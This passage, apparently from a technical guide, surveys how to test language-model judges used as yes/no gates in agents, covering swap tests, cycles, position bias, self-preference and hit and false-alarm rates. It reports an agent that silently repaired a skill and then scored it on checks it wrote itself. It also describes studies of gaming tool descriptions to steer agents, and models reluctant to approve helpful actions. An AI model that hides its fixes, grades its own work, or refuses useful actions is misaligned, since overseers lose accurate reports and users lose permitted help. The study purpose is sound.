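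| Fault in the judge | Is B better than A? | Is A worse than B? | Is B worse than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | contradiction | contradiction | passes |
| Always favours the first tool named | contradiction | passes | contradiction |
| Reads "worse" as "better" | passes | contradiction | contradiction |
| Has the ranking upside down | passes | passes | passes |

Older models often failed to register negations. When Liu and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini to compare how relevant two documents were, its answers to the plain and negated questions were compatible only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. Newer models still have this problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that ask for a name or a thing instead of a yes or no. The models often gave the same answer to a question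 and its negation.

### Comparing three tools

A ranking has to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If a model answers otherwise, its answers form a cycle, and at least one of the three is wrong. This check can expose a fault that the swap test misses, because the answers about each pair may be consistent on their own.

Comparing three tools in pairs takes three comparisons, which can come out in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, so a judge that answers at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Random answers are less likely to avoid cycles when there are more tools. With five tools there are ten comparisons and 1,024 possible patterns, of which only 120 are rankings.

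A vague question can also produce a cycle. In Minecraft, a golden pickaxe is faster than a stone one, a stone one is faster and more durable than a wooden one, and a wooden one lasts longer than a golden one. If the judge switches between speed and durability, each answer is defensible, but the three can't all be true under any single meaning of "better".

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured cycles in verdicts on which of two chatbot replies was better. GPT-4 Turbo produced a cycle on 4.0% of the instructions when the three chatbots being compared clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% whatever the quality gap, which is not far from the rate for random verdicts. Position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt, explained some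 of the cycles. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced cycles among verdicts that had passed the swap test, which Xu and colleagues attribute to shifting criteria.

Later models don't clearly produce fewer cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Averages like these can hide that cycles are concentrated in a few cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges had average rates between 0.8% and 4.1%, but the median document had no cycles. Most of the cycles came from a few documents, typically those with summaries of similar quality.

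These studies concern matters of taste or quality, where a cycle might be acceptable. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also tested factual questions, asking which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, about every pair of 50 items many times. Their test is stricter than looking for cycles. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models violated this rule more than random noise around one ranking would produce, even when the wording and the order of the two items stayed the same.

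Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models have several rankings, each coherent in itself, and use one or another when they answer. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4's answers about city populations, but GPT-OSS-20B's answers needed about two. If this is right, a contradiction about pickaxes may come from switching between rankings rather than from random error that averages out.

Models often produced more cycles when they reasoned before answering. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. In Liu and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 93% to 79% when DeepSeek's model reasoned first, perhaps because it applied a different standard each time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with reasoning, even though accuracy went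 up.

A model's answers can also be consistent with each other but often wrong. When Liu and colleagues had models put events in order of time, Phi-3-mini had the best transitivity of the ten models that answered directly, with 97% of five-item sets free of cycles. It also had the lowest agreement with human annotators, at 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A model can get such a result by favouring whichever item comes first in the prompt. If the tester always names the tools in the same list order, this habit produces a ranking that has no cycles but only copies the list.

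### Repeating the same question

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question again. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Repetition only detects inconsistency, so a model that always says yes will pass.

Some instability is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer each time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

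Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on standard comparisons of chatbot answers. On one set, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. In a pilot, reversing the order of the two answers barely changed one judge's flip rate (2.86% and 2.89%), so this instability seems separate from position bias.

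Verdicts flip mostly when the model is nearly undecided. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five passes with Jev, a specialised yes-or-no judge. Every verdict that changed was on a case where Jev's average probability of a yes was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Variation at temperature zero comes mostly from rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), identify varying server load as the main reason for the variation. The person asking about a pickaxe can't see or control how many other people are using the server.

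Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) showed this on a small Qwen model in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They compared the model's choice of next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 points, always where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. In another test, using more precise numbers eliminated the changes but took about twice the memory and computation.

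This can happen at only one or two points in a one-word reply, but at hundreds in a page of reasoning. In the same study, 54% of a small model's solutions to mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. A model that reasons before judging a tool may therefore reason differently each time, though it will often reach the same verdict.

Server software can remove the variation. In one test in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal operation and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode makes a fault easier to reproduce. It also guarantees a perfect score on the repetition test without making any answer more accurate, because a near-tie between yes and no now produces the same answer every time.

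### A test sheet for four pickaxes

Suppose a tester wants to check a model's answers about which of two pickaxes breaks a block of stone faster. The four pickaxes are wooden, stone, iron and golden, which make six pairs. Each pair gets four questions, so there are 24 questions. Asking each question three times, each time in a new conversation, takes 72 calls.

The answers below are invented. The first four columns of answers come from the first run, and the last column counts the questions whose answer changed in a later run.

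| A and B | A faster than B? | B faster than A? | A slower than B? | B slower than A? | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stone, wooden | yes | no | no | yes | 0 |
| iron, wooden | yes | no | no | yes | 0 |
| iron, stone | yes | no | no | yes | 0 |
| golden, wooden | no | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| golden, stone | yes | no | no | yes | 0 |
| golden, iron | no | no | yes | no | 2 |

The answers in a consistent row are either "yes, no, no, yes" or "no, yes, yes, no." The last row fails the swap test because the model answers "no" both times when asked whether one pickaxe is faster than the other. At least one of the four answers in that row is wrong. The same row also stands out in the repeated runs.

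The other five rows pass every check on a single pair, but three of them form a cycle in which stone is faster than wooden, wooden is faster than golden, and golden is faster than stone. At least one of these three rows must be wrong, and because the four answers within each row agree, all four answers in that row must be wrong. With the error in the last row, at least 5 of the 24 answers are wrong, or 21%.

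Cycles can't always be added up this way. With four tools, one wrong comparison can create two cycles, so counting one error per cycle would overstate the minimum number of errors. The safe method is to compare the answers with every ranking and take the smallest number of disagreements. Four tools have 24 rankings, which a short program can check quickly.

Three rankings tie for the best fit to the answers, with 5 disagreements each, and all three put iron first. In the unmodified game, the golden pickaxe is the fastest, followed by iron, stone and wooden. Compared with that order, the model made 7 mistakes (29%), four about golden and wooden and three about golden and iron. Choosing the ranking that best fits the answers would therefore have picked the wrong tool as the fastest. But the golden pickaxe appears in every row that fails on its own and in two of the three rows of the cycle,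 so the tester knows to look it up or try it in the game first.

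## Influences other than quality: order, names, descriptions and authorship

A model can answer consistently about tools for the wrong reason. Suppose it always answers that a golden pickaxe is better than an iron one. That answer may be based on how quickly each breaks stone, or only on an association between the word "golden" and quality. To find out, a tester can put both speeds in the prompt and ask about "tool P" and "tool Q", then ask again with the usual names. If the answer changes, the names are probably responsible, because the facts are the same both times. The tester needs to run each version several times, because answers also vary by chance.

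The same method works for any feature that shouldn't matter. The tester keeps what the tools do fixed and changes one feature at a time. If the name and the description change together, the tester can't tell which one changed the answer. The tester also has to rotate the order of the tools so that each appears equally often in each position. For three tools, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are enough. Without rotation, a tendency to pick the first tool looks like a preference for the particular tool in that position.

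### Picking from five interchangeable tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, applied this method to APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services. They assembled ten groups of five APIs that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could fulfil. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list so that each API came first once.

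A model with no preference would give each API a fifth of its choices. The bias score measures the distance from that even split. For *K* APIs with shares *P₁* to *P_K*, it is

δ = ½ Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

δ is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal. If one API gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4. Blankenstein and colleagues calculate one score for the APIs and another for the positions in the list, and average the two.

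| Model | API bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The combined scores are worse than they look, because most are only slightly below 0.4, the score of a model that always picks the first API or always picks the same one. A model that always picked the first API would score 0.8 for position and 0 for API, since rotation puts each API first equally often. A model that always picked the same API would score the reverse, so both would average 0.4.

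Within a group, models usually strongly preferred either one API or one position. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely on order when no API stands out. That is plausible, but part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a model that keeps choosing the same API as the list rotates can't also keep choosing the same position.

A model's preference for a particular API is harder to explain. Blankenstein and colleagues tried to predict each API's share from seven features, including its age, its number of parameters and the promotional words in its description. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request in meaning, but the correlation was only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Together, the seven features explained 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini and 39% for ToolLLaMA. With only 50 APIs, seven random features would explain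 about 14% on average, so the result for GPT-4.1 mini is no better than chance.

Experiments that changed the text were more informative. Replacing descriptions with random characters shifted choices more than replacing names did, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least effect. When the least popular API in a group received the most popular one's description, the two APIs' shares of the choices sometimes switched and sometimes barely changed. Removing nearly all the meaningful text made the choices more uneven, so some of the preference must come from something other than the text's meaning.

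Training is one possible source of a model's preference for a particular tool. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single API. That API's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which is still below an equal share of 20%.

In their remedy, a small model first lists the APIs that can handle the request, and ordinary code then picks one of them at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the APIs the small model listed were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones.

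The first step is close to the question "Can a player mine stone with this tool?", and the model's mistakes were mostly answering no when the correct answer was yes. The random choice makes sense only if the remaining tools are equally good, so an agent with both a stone and an iron pickaxe shouldn't choose between them at random when speed matters.

### Changing one field at a time

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting tools to models. A model choosing between MCP tools sees a server name, a tool name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs that the tool accepts, but not the tool's code. Tools with the same purpose can have very different schemas. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports 169 entries called `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters,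 in a collection of 367,174 MCP tools.

They tested five models on five tasks, such as sending an email and placing an order, with 50 requests per task. Each request came with two, three or five tools that differed in just one of the four fields. For names and schemas, the two versions were a common form and a rarer one. For descriptions, they were a full explanation and a brief one. Li and colleagues rotated the order and used a statistical model to separate the effect of the field from the effect of position:

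Pr(tool *i*) = exp(β*xᵢ* + γ*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(β*xⱼ* + γ*ⱼ*)

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if tool *i* has the common form or the full description, and 0 otherwise. β is the strength of the preference for that version, and γ*ᵢ* is the advantage of position *i* over the last position.

Suppose there are two tools, the first position is worth 2, and only the second tool has the favoured version. If β is 1.48, the median size of the clear effects for server names, the model picks the second tool 37% of the time. If β is 3.82, the median for schemas, it picks the second tool 86% of the time. A typical schema effect can therefore outweigh this position advantage, while a typical name effect can't.

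| Field that differs (three tools) | Estimates clearly different from zero |
|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 |
| Description | 21 of 30 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 |

When only the tool names differed, models often picked the tool listed first. When asked to create an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, four of the five models picked the first of three tools in 79% to 96% of trials, where an even split would give 33%. When asked to place an order using one of two tools, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials, whether the tool names or the server names differed. The tools were equivalent, so picking the first did no harm. When a request asked to copy in another recipient and only one tool could do it, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

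The schema effects are harder to dismiss as bias. Renaming an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Models may reasonably take `recipient_id` to mean an account number that the user hasn't supplied. When Li and colleagues added the same explanation of the field to both tools, the difference mostly disappeared. But this guess can still lead to a wrong choice. When the only tool that could copy in another recipient had a field called `recipient_id`, three models picked that tool in only 53% to 67% of trials, and otherwise picked one that couldn't do the job.

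This seems to contradict *BiasBusters*, where parameters mattered least, but Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameters' descriptions, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. Li and colleagues also used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The same models might choose more carefully in an agent that lets them reason more. A little reasoning doesn't eliminate bias, though, since the models in *BiasBusters* were biased despite writing a short chain of reasoning before each choice.

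### Rewriting the description

Editing a tool's description can also change a model's choice, even when the tool stays the same, and sellers of tools can exploit this. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool, edited one copy's description, and tested each pair in both orders. Some edits, such as rewriting the description in a professional or casual tone, had little effect. The most effective combination of edits led both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited copy more than ten times as often as the original.

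Rotating the order was essential here too, because even when both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second copy.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will solve the problem, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They suggest giving the model a trustworthy record of how each tool has performed. For the mining rule, this record could show which tools have yielded stone in earlier attempts, so the rule would no longer depend on what a tool's name suggests.

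### Position bias when a model judges two options

Position bias also affects judgements of which of two answers is better. In studies from 2023 and 2024, swapping the order of the answers often changed 25% to 50% of a judge's verdicts. This bias has since shrunk, though not for every model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. Among the 16 judges in their swap test, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on a set of chatbot answers and 17% on a harder set in which one answer was objectively correct.

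Order bias can also be measured by how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. A model's size and price are only rough guides to this bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 although it is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased model.

A low score doesn't mean that order has no effect. Suppose there are no ties, and a judge picks the first option in both orders for a share *a* of the pairs and the last option in both orders for a share *b*. The score is then

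|*a* − *b*| / 2

If *a* and *b* are both 10%, the score is zero even though order decides the verdict in a fifth of the pairs, so a tester needs to count changed verdicts as well as measure the overall lean. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges and also the most repeatable verdicts.

Position bias can favour either the first or the second option. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order biased Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries, and the model chose the second summary in 87% of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash was close to neutral. The direction can also differ between studies of the same model. GPT-4o mini usually favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it chose the first-shown answer in most of its repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

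Position bias is usually strongest when the choice is close, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The yes-no bias that Huang measured showed the same pattern.

### From choosing a tool to answering yes or no

Most of this evidence comes from models choosing from a list or picking the better of two options, whereas `Rule_4_mine` uses a yes-or-no answer. A model that must pick one of two identical tools can harmlessly take the first, and may still correctly answer "no" if asked whether the first is better than the second. The MCP study's 92% to 100% rate of choosing the first tool therefore can't be used to estimate how often a gate gives a wrong yes.

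The rule always names the inventory item first and the wood pickaxe second. If a similar bias carries over, a preference for the first-named tool would therefore produce false yeses, and a preference for the second would produce false noes. Together, the swap test and the questions with "worse" would distinguish either preference from a general tendency to answer yes or no.

The effect of names and descriptions is just as simple to test. The tester can state the facts that decide the question, give the sword a more impressive name or a longer description, and count how often the answer changes from no to yes. None of the tool-selection studies did this, so the size of the effect on a yes-or-no gate is unknown.

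### Judging one's own work

In an agent, the same model may write something and then decide whether it is good enough. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which.

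A strong model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed and compared its judges:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is two places. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this difference by about 0.09 places.

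The pattern was less uniform in *UDA* (2025), where some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. The differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that models often have good reason to prefer their own work. They used mathematics, factual and programming tasks with checkable answers, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. The preference is mostly justified because a good model is usually right, but that is little help to a gate meant to catch the wrong answers.

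Those exceptions may have less to do with authorship than they seem. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65% and other models' wrong answers about 42%, so authorship could account for 23 points. On mathematics problems, it gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher probability than its own. Across all their experiments, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference went beyond the baseline set by other models' wrong answers.

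This doesn't cancel the result from Ansari and colleagues, who used much newer models and compared different judges of the same answer. But a model could produce their result without recognising its own writing. A model that wrongly rates a drug as the best treatment will recommend it in its answer and then approve of the recommendation as a judge. Recognition may still play a part, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found more self-preference where judges correctly identified an output as their own, especially for code.

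The cause may not matter much for a rule inside an agent, since beliefs shared by the judge and the author are enough to make the judge miss a mistake. Hiding the author's name won't prevent this. A judge from a different family of models might, if it doesn't share the mistake.

### Tools that the model wrote itself

Some agents write their own tools, so self-preference could affect which tools they keep. No published study appears to have tested whether a model judges a tool more favourably because it wrote the tool. The nearest studies measure the usefulness of self-written "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load for a task.

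In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered their success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that self-written skills helped, though less than ones written by people. If agents overrate their own tools, the *SkillsBench* result is more worrying, because a gate could approve tools that make the agent worse.

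A direct test could borrow the method of Ansari and colleagues. Several models would write a tool for the same job, and each would then say whether every tool, including its own, does that job. For any given tool, the bias would be

share of yes answers from its author − average share of yes answers from the other models

Running the tools would show which of the yes answers were false. Someone other than a tool's author should write the checks and keep the tool's files locked while the checks run. *AEVAL* (2026) describes an agent testing a skill that failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent repaired the skill without reporting the repair, reran it, and scored it 100% on checks that the agent had written after seeing the corrected output.

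## Measuring the gate against known answers

Consistency checks show only the minimum number of mistakes a model has made, and a model that ranks every tool backwards passes them all. To learn how often a gate is wrong, a tester needs a labelled test set, a list of questions with their correct answers.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to get come from a game's own rules. An earlier example asked whether a player who carries only a given tool will receive stone from a stone block. In unmodified Minecraft the answer is yes for every pickaxe and no for everything else, so a short program can label every item in the game. But hundreds of those items, such as saplings, are obviously useless for mining, and a model that rejects them all may still accept a sword. The tester should therefore choose "no" cases that are mostly items a model might mistakenly accept, such as axes and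 shovels.

Known answers can also come from logs. If an agent with only a sword tried to mine stone and failed, the tester can record a "no" for the sword, though the attempt may have failed for another reason, such as the block being out of reach. Logs also omit the actions that the gate blocked, so they can't be used to find its false noes. Where a mistake would only waste a step, the tester can let a random sample of blocked actions through and see whether they work.

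In a trial, the tester gives the agent one tool, has it break a stone block and checks the inventory. This also works in Mars, where the wiki may be wrong. To try a command that deletes files, the tester needs a disposable copy of the system.

Labels for plans are harder to get, because several different actions may be right at the same step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore uses the outcome of the whole attempt as the label for every prediction the agent made during it.

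### Two gates with the same accuracy

On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, a gate that always answers yes scores 50%, and so does one that always answers no. Real models with similar scores can behave almost as differently. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models on When2Call, a benchmark about whether to call a tool. Google's gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini 64%, averaged over cases where calling was right and cases where it was wrong. The Google model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the Microsoft model called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

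Two rates show the difference. The hit rate *H* is the share of yes answers among cases where yes is right. The false-alarm rate *F*, or rate of false yeses, is the share of yes answers among cases where no is right. The rate of false noes is 1 − *H*.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, turns these rates into a measure of skill and a measure of readiness to say yes. It assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence, and that the judge says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Cases where yes is right tend to give more evidence, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and the criterion is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them:

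*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A judge that can't tell the cases apart has a *d'* of 0. A negative *c* means the judge leans toward yes, and a positive *c* means it leans toward no.

Suppose a gate has *H* = 0.90 and *F* = 0.20. Then *z*(*H*) is 1.28 and *z*(*F*) is −0.84, so *d'* is 2.12 and *c* is −0.22. The table compares this gate with one that has the opposite lean. The last three rows assume 1,000 cases, of which 100 should get a yes.

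| | Ready gate | Reluctant gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity *d'* | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion *c* | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Yes answers in 1,000 cases | 270 | 170 |
| Wrong yes answers | 180 (67%) | 90 (53%) |
| Wrong no answers | 10 | 20 |

The formulas also work in reverse. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the theory to human memory, gives them as

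*H* = Φ(*d'*/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d'*/2 − *c*)

where Φ is the inverse of *z*. If a developer could raise the criterion of either gate to 1 without changing its sensitivity, it would have a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It would approve few bad actions and block almost half the good ones.

A judge that answers yes too rarely blocks too much in the mining rule, but it lets bad actions through in Captain Hook's `llm_gate`, where a yes stops the agent.

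*H* and *F* need adjusting in small tests. If a model gets every yes case right, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. Dong and colleagues avoid this by adding half a yes to the count and one case to the total, so 50 hits out of 50 become 50.5 out of 51. Because *d'* assumes equal widths, a large change in *c* can also look like a change in skill. When Dong and colleagues changed one model's criterion, its *d'* on a benchmark rose by 0.72, although a measure that doesn't depend on the criterion barely changed.

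### When the right answer is rarely yes

The ready gate is right in 85% of the cases on a balanced test, yet two thirds of its yes answers are wrong when only a tenth of real cases deserve a yes. If *p* is the share of cases where yes is right, which statisticians call the base rate, then

share of yes answers that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*F* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The ready gate now scores 81%, while code that always returns no would score 90% and block every good action. When yes is usually right, a gate that says yes too often can score well. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that decides whether to mark damaged buildings as "Red", points out that a model can score higher on a test full of Red buildings by using that label more readily.

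`Rule_4_mine` is an extreme case, because in ordinary play the right answer is no whenever the model's reply can change the result. The base rate of yes answers is therefore practically zero, and nearly every yes that affects the result is wrong, however well the model does on a balanced test. A developer should estimate the base rate from the cases that reach the gate and can change its decision.

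Another option is to put the base rate in the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with models that judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made the models more ready to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. This supports treating skill and readiness as separate. But the prompt isn't a precise control, because after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), models from five of the six families gave the stated share too much weight.

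### How many cases are enough

If a gate's error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of 3% and 100 trials, that chance is about 5%. After a perfect score on 100 questions, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

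False yeses and false noes need separate counts. If the right answer is yes for half of the 100 questions, only the other 50 can reveal a false yes, and even with a perfect score on those, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%. If the measured hit rate is 90% on 50 cases, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%.

A false-alarm rate of a few percent can matter a lot when the correct answer is rarely yes. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, 23% of the yes answers are wrong at a base rate of 10%, and 77% are wrong at a base rate of 1%.

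The trials also have to be independent. Asking about the same sword 100 times measures how stable one answer is, but gives almost no information about axes. Ten wordings for each of ten tools are closer to ten trials than to a hundred if the model's mistakes depend on the tool rather than the wording. If a game has few tools, the tester can avoid this problem by asking about every one. This gives a complete list of the model's mistakes, except those that vary between runs or appear only in other prompts.

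### A test with computed answers

The most detailed study of this kind is FLIPACT, a test that Dong and colleagues built in 2026. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is "a wise choice in this situation". For example, the test asks about using a humidifier both in a very dry room, where the right answer is yes, and in a dangerously wet one, where it is no. A model that has learned only that humidifiers are useful will get one of the two wrong.

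A rule computes every answer. The state of the room is a whole number *v*, with 0 as normal, negative numbers as too dry and positive ones as too wet. A tool shifts the state by one to three steps in one direction. If the shift is *s*, the gain is

Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + *s*|

and the right answer is yes only if the gain is positive. An ice bath cools by two steps. For a person who is very hot (*v* = 2), it brings the temperature back to normal, a gain of 2. For someone who is slightly hot (*v* = 1), it overshoots and leaves them slightly cold. The gain is 0, so the answer is no.

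Language models were used only to describe the tools. Two models reviewed candidate tools from ten sources, including dictionaries and Wikipedia, and recorded what each tool changes, in which direction and how strongly. Code then combined the tools with situations and balanced the set so that each situation has equal numbers of yes and no answers. As a check, Dong and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the questions, and it did no better than chance on new situations and tools. A third model, from another company, agreed with 92% of the recorded kinds of effect but only 67% of the recorded strengths. Simulating errors at that rate hardly changed the ranking of the tested models and made them appear more willing to say yes, so such errors can't explain the reluctance described below.

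Because each question has a score, Dong and colleagues could fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(*a*(Δ*U* − τ))

σ is the same S-shaped function that Huang used. The slope *a* measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the gain at which the fitted chance of a yes is one half. A positive τ means that the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants.

### Reluctance, and a preference for "No"

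The study covered 44 open models, 39 of them with reasoning turned off. The researchers could estimate a criterion well for 21 of those 39, and 18 of the 21 were reluctant to say yes. The typical model in this group said yes to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. No model in the study got more than 69% of the questions right, where guessing would give 50%.

The exact values of τ are less reliable than their signs. For 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers did not reach one half at any score, so τ comes from extending the fitted curve.

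Some of the reluctance was a preference for the word "No". To separate this preference from real reluctance to use the tool, Dong and colleagues also asked 16 of the models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool is a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. If τ₀ is the model's real threshold and *b* is its preference for "No", the criterion is τ₀ + *b* in the normal wording and τ₀ − *b* in the reversed one. Half the sum of the two criteria gives the threshold, and half their difference gives the preference.

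| Model | Normal wording | Threshold τ₀ | Preference for "No" *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Qwen3.5-9B and phi-4 both look reluctant in the normal wording, but they need different fixes. Qwen3.5-9B mostly answers "No" regardless of the wording, so it would approve too much if the question were whether the tool is a mistake. Phi-4 is reluctant to endorse the tool in either wording. Four of the 16 models had a strong preference for "No" and a threshold close to zero, and the other twelve stayed reluctant after correcting for that preference. Jev, the specialised judge mentioned earlier, was also reluctant even though it returns a probability instead of a word, so a preference for "No" can't fully explain the reluctance.

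The available answers also affect the criterion. On When2Call, Jev was strongly biased toward calling the tool (*c* = −1.15) when it judged a single statement. When it could also choose to ask the user a question, its criterion was close to neutral (+0.02). Some of the apparent bias may just reflect the lack of a suitable answer.

### Actions that gain nothing

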